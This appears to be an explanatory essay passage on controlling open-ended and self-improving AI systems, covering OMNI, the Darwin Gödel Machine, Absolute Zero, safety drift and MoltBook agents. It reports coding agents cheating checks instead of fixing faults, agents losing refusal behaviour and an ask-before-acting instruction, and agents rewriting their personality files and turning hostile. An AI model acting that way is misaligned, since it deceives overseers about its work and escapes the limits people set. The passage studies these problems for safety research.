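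Three runs with different random seeds went through these stages, so the outcome was not due to luck, though it surprised the researchers. Anyone who had seen one run could have predicted the next one well. This predictability is useful only if the first run is harmless and the second starts under the same conditions.

When the researchers varied the playground less between games, fewer strategies appeared, and some hiders ran away holding boxes as shields. In training runs that used much smaller batches of experience for each update, the players never reached the fourth stage. The researchers could change the outcome through the initial conditions, but they had to test each change to learn its effect. They also thought the game had no further strategies after the sixth stage, so it was open-ended for only a limited time.

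### The same picture from two different networks

Even if two methods lead to the same output, the resulting systems may differ in what they can easily produce next. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a picture of a skull from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images. Visitors saw 15 images at a time and chose the ones they liked, and the program produced variations of those, with no overall target. A small neural network generated each image by calculating the colour of every point from its position.

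Kumar and colleagues gave a second network the same architecture as the Picbreeder network that produced the skull, but with random starting weights, and trained it directly to reproduce the skull. The two pictures were practically identical. They also drew what each unit in the networks computed. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appeared early, and separate units handled features such as the eyes and mouth. The directly trained network had no clear symmetry until its last layer.

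The difference showed when the researchers changed single weights. Some changes to the Picbreeder network made the skull wink or opened its mouth, while changes to the other network produced meaningless distortions. Two other Picbreeder images gave similar results.

A designer could copy a well-behaved open-ended system by training a second system on its outputs. The copy might match the original on every test and still change differently once it starts learning on its own. This would matter because an open-ended system builds new artefacts by modifying old ones.

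But the experiment doesn't establish that open-ended search caused the tidier structure, because Picbreeder also grew its networks from small ones, while direct training started with a full-sized network. Kumar and colleagues present their work as a position paper about a toy problem, and don't claim that Picbreeder is a better training method. Their evidence about language models is much weaker. In one example, GPT-3, a 2020 model, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but gave the wrong total for chickens, ducks and geese.

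### Letting a language model choose the tasks

In a large enough world, a learner can spend forever on tasks that are new but pointless, such as laying a table in slightly different ways. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to steer a learner away from such tasks. The idea is that the model has learned something about what people find interesting from human writing.

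OMNI first looks for tasks on which the learner's success rate is changing. It keeps a running average of the recent success rate, $p_{\text{recent}}$, and a second, slower average, $p_{\text{gradual}}$. Apart from an adjustment that gives more weight to hard tasks, learning progress is

$$\text{LP} = \lvert p_{\text{recent}} - p_{\text{gradual}} \rvert.$$

A task that is impossible or already mastered has no learning progress, but a task the learner is forgetting does, so the learner returns to it. OMNI then gives a language model a description of the world and a list of what the learner can already do, and asks which tasks are interesting. It multiplies the weight of those the model labels boring by 0.001.

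The researchers tested this in Crafter, a simple two-dimensional version of the game Minecraft. There were 15 interesting tasks, such as making a pickaxe, 90 boring ones, such as collecting seven pieces of wood, and 1,023 impossible ones. If all the interesting and boring tasks showed equal progress, only 14% of practice would go to the interesting ones without the language model, and more than 99% with it. These were the median results of ten runs:

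| How the learner's tasks were chosen | Interesting tasks learned (of 15) | All tasks learned (of 105 possible) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 4 |
| By learning progress | 9 | 55 |
| By learning progress and interest | 14 | 82 |

The learner mastered more of the boring tasks too, presumably because the skills overlap. OMNI did about as well as a version that used the researchers' own list of interesting tasks. However, the researchers had made the boring tasks mostly by repeating the interesting ones, so a language model could easily recognise them.

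In another experiment, set in a simulated kitchen, GPT-4 invented the tasks and wrote the code to check whether the learner had completed them. The designers wrote only the instructions and the description of the kitchen, but they still influenced the whole run because GPT-4 applied the same instructions to each new list of skills. This is a promising form of coarse control. But making a new poison can also be an interesting task, and the experiments did not test whether a language model could keep a learner away from a whole class of tasks.

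### Systems that rewrite their code or write their own exercises

In 2025, Jenny Zhang and her colleagues introduced the Darwin Gödel Machine. It starts with one coding agent, a program that lets a language model edit files and run commands. The language model never changes. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent studies records of its own failures and rewrites part of its code. The system tests the new version and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

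After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20% to 50% on a test of repairing real software and from 14% to 31% on a second programming test. A version of the system that kept only the latest agent did worse, which suggests that old and mediocre agents were worth saving. In some cases, an agent passed a check by cheating instead of correcting the fault.

Some of the changes in the best agent's line of descent lowered the score. Later in 2025, Wenyi Wang and colleagues reported that an agent's own score poorly predicts how good its descendants will be, and they built a system that judges agents by their descendants' scores. Ferguson and Lalejini found much the same with evolving programs, whose chance of success could jump while their best score stayed the same.

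Absolute Zero, which Andrew Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2025, changes the language model's weights. The same model invents small programming problems and tries to solve them, and a computer runs the programs to check the answers. The model earns a reward for solving a problem and another for inventing one of the right difficulty. If it solves a problem in a share $s$ of its attempts, the reward for inventing that problem is

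$$r = \begin{cases} 1 - s & \text{if } s > 0, \\ 0 & \text{if } s = 0. \end{cases}$$

A problem that it solves once in eight attempts therefore earns 0.875. As with regret, one that it always or never solves earns nothing.

The run can start from a single program that returns its input unchanged. The choice of language model mattered much more than this starting program. A 7-billion-weight Qwen model, already trained on code, improved from 40.2 to 50.4 on a set of mathematics and programming tests, while an 8-billion-weight Llama model improved only from 16.0 to 19.2. The researchers also saw some reasoning from the Llama model that worried them, and called for further work on safety.

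Neither system is fully open-ended. The Darwin Gödel Machine is scored on a fixed test, and Absolute Zero uses one kind of exercise. But in both, the designers chose a starting model and a rule for improvement, and the system generated the sequence of lessons or changes. Both rules rewarded ability but not good behaviour.

### Safety that weakens as agents improve

Shuai Shao, Qihan Ren and colleagues (2025) studied how self-improvement affects agents' safety, and called unintended harmful changes "misevolution". They looked at four parts of an agent that can change: its model's weights, its memory of past tasks, the tools it makes or collects, and its workflow (the sequence of steps it follows).

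Some of the changes were large, although nobody had set out to make the agents less safe. One coding agent refused 99.4% of harmful programming requests before it began to accumulate memories of its work, and 54.4% afterwards. Another system's refusal rate fell from 46.3% to 6.3% after it optimised its workflow for ordinary programming. Models that had trained on their own exercises, including some from Absolute Zero, also tended to become less safe.

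The memory result is especially relevant to initial conditions because the model's weights stayed the same. A developer could have tested the model thoroughly, found that it refused nearly every harmful request, and still released an agent that lost much of this caution through ordinary use. Reminding the agent that its memories were only for reference restored some of its caution. However, a refusal rate measures only one aspect of safety, and a before-and-after comparison doesn't show how much the result would vary if the agent started again and had different experiences.

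The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) lists many later studies of such changes. Some report that when agents condense their memories, they lose restrictions on how they may use a source, much as the OpenClaw agent lost its instruction to ask before acting. Others report that drift can spread from one agent to another.

*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) makes the stronger claim that safety must decay in any isolated system that trains on its own outputs. The argument starts from the fact that each generation learns from a limited sample. Suppose one in 1,000 of a model's outputs is a safe response to a rare kind of emergency. A sample of 1,000 outputs has a 37% chance of containing none of these responses, which would leave the next generation with no examples to learn from. These losses accumulate over many generations.

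This is a good reason to expect drift, but not necessarily drift towards harm. Random sampling can lose rare dangerous behaviour as easily as rare safe behaviour. For safety to decay on balance, safe behaviour must be harder to maintain than unsafe behaviour, or the system must reward something that conflicts with safety. The misevolution results suggest that at least one of these conditions sometimes holds. The argument also assumes that nobody adds fresh examples or removes bad ones, which a designer using closed-loop steering would do.

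### Loops that settle down

Some loops of AI models end up in similar states wherever they start, so small changes do not always accumulate and make repeated runs drift further apart.

Jérémy Perez and colleagues (2024) studied this with a version of the game of telephone. One language model received a text, wrote a new version and passed it on to the next, for 50 generations. The researchers ran several chains from each starting text and measured properties such as length and toxicity (how offensive the text is). They then fitted a straight line that predicts the final value $y$ of a property from its initial value $x$:

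$$y = a + bx.$$

If $b$ is 1, differences between the starting texts remain in full, and if $b$ is 0, all chains end at the same value on average. The line also gives an estimate of the attractor, $a/(1-b)$, which is the value a chain would leave unchanged.

For example, suppose texts that start with a toxicity of 0.8 end at 0.14 on average, and texts that start at 0.2 end at 0.08. Then $b$ is 0.1 and $a$ is 0.06, so a tenth of the initial difference remains, and the attractor is at about 0.07. Perez and colleagues found that attraction was stronger for toxicity than for length, and stronger when the instructions were freer. Chains that had to continue a text or take inspiration from it kept less of their starting point than chains that had to rephrase it.

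One explanation for why more freedom did not bring more variety is that the model's own tendencies determine more of the output when the instructions specify less. If so, someone who wants to influence these chains should choose the model and the instructions carefully and worry less about the first text.

Arend Hintze and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with pictures. One program drew an image from a description, another described the image, and the first drew a new image from that description. The researchers ran 700 such loops, starting from many descriptions and varying how much randomness the programs used. The images converged on about a dozen common motifs, such as lighthouses, cathedrals and city streets at night.

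### Whether convergence is a form of control

An attractor helps a designer predict the outcome. Someone who has watched the picture loops can say that a new one will probably end in one of twelve motifs. But this is control only if the designer can choose the attractor, or at least likes the one the system has, and nobody chose the motifs in the picture loops, such as lighthouses.

Convergence also ends open-endedness, because the pictures stop being novel to anyone who has learned the twelve motifs. If a designer made a system safe by letting it converge, the system would be predictable but would no longer discover anything.

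However, a system can converge in one respect and keep changing in another. A designer would want strong attractors for the system's dispositions but only weak ones for its discoveries. For example, if every chain of texts became inoffensive while its subject kept changing, the designer would have coarse control over tone without losing novelty. The results on toxicity and length suggest this is possible, because different properties of the same texts converged to different degrees.

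These loops are poor models of some open-ended systems, because they receive no new material and don't select for novelty. POET favours unfamiliar courses, and OMNI adds tasks the learner hasn't mastered. Such rules push against convergence, so they might weaken desirable attractors as well as undesirable ones. An experiment could select for novel subjects in the text chains and measure whether toxicity still converged.

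### Agents on MoltBook

MoltBook is a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote, while people are only supposed to watch. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collected the activity of 148,000 agents during the site's first month, from late January to the end of February 2026. To look for drift, it compared each agent's posts with its profile description, before and after the agent's most popular post. The match was weaker afterwards for 71% of 9,214 agents, and the average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256.

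Feng and colleagues interpret this as agents drifting away from their stated identities in response to approval, but their other figures suggest different explanations. Similarity to the profile was already falling during the agents' first week, regardless of votes, so posts made after almost any moment would tend to match the profile less well than earlier ones. In addition, 57% of all posts were standardised messages for trading a digital token, rising to 96% on 9 February. An agent that started posting these messages would seem to drift even if nobody had voted for its posts. A comparison with similar agents that never had a popular post would help to separate these causes.

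*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports the opposite result. It compares each agent's next posts with its earlier successful and unsuccessful ones. On average, the new posts were no closer to the successful posts than to the unsuccessful ones, and randomly shuffling the feedback gave the same result. The two studies measure different things, since an agent can move away from its profile without moving towards what others like. But together they give little support to the idea that votes caused the drift.

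The profiles were also a poor guide to begin with. Only 5.8% of posts closely matched their author's profile, compared with 5% expected from random pairings. The agents' private settings may matter more. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes earlier research in which an agent's behaviour depended mainly on SOUL.md, the file that sets out its personality, and very little on social feedback.

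If the owner allows it, an agent can edit this file, which is then no longer a fixed initial condition. *Behavioral Determinants* cites a 2026 report by Shambaugh of agents that drifted in personality and became hostile. A designer could prevent the agent from editing the file by making it read-only, although the agent's memory might still change how it acts on the file's contents.

Such reports can show that something is possible, but not how often it happens or why. An agent that attacks someone gets more attention than the thousands that edit their files harmlessly. Outsiders rarely know an agent's original instructions, what its owner told it later, or which changes it made on its own. On MoltBook, they may not even know whether an agent wrote a post. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) explains that anyone with an access key could post in the name of a registered agent. It also reports that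 Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most widely shared screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist.

### The experiments proposed in 2020

Ecoffet and colleagues proposed several direct tests of control over open-ended systems. The first was to fork a run into copies with different random seeds. Researchers have since done this with image classifiers and with programs evolved to solve a fixed problem. The text chains are similar, because several started from the same text. POET's developers compared only complete runs, and neither they nor the hide-and-seek team forked a run partway through.

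POET would be a convenient system for this experiment, because Wang and colleagues already have a measure of how much two courses differ. They divide each of five obstacle settings by its maximum and calculate

$$d(A,B) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{5}}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{5}(a_i - b_i)^2},$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the resulting values for the two courses. The distance is 0 for identical settings and 1 between a flat course and one with every setting at its maximum. Two courses that differ only in roughness, by a quarter of the maximum, are about 0.11 apart. Researchers could fork a run early and late, and compare how far apart the solved courses end up. The main obstacle in 2019 was cost, since one run took about ten days on 256 processor cores.

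The second proposal was to vary the conditions widely and look for those that reliably change the outcome. Several teams have done parts of this. Baker and colleagues varied the playground, Perez and colleagues varied the instructions, and Hintze and colleagues varied the amount of randomness. But the hide-and-seek and POET teams mainly wanted to learn what made their systems work. A study of control would first choose an outcome, such as walkers that can cross gaps but not climb stumps, and measure how often each setting produced it.

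The third proposal was the controller, a second program trained to choose the system's incentives, and none of the systems described above has one. OMNI's language model is similar in that it keeps choosing tasks as the learner improves, but it was not trained to bring about a particular result. A real test would give the controller goals it had not seen in training, because a controller that had only memorised which settings produced which outcomes would be of little use for new goals.

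Ecoffet and colleagues also suggested a benchmark for finding good things without ever trying bad ones. In its simplest form, a search must discover as many new robot behaviours as it can without testing any that drive the robot into a wall. This is a small version of the laboratory's problem with medicines and poisons. Comparing the number of behaviours found with and without the restriction would measure how much discovery the designer gives up for safety.
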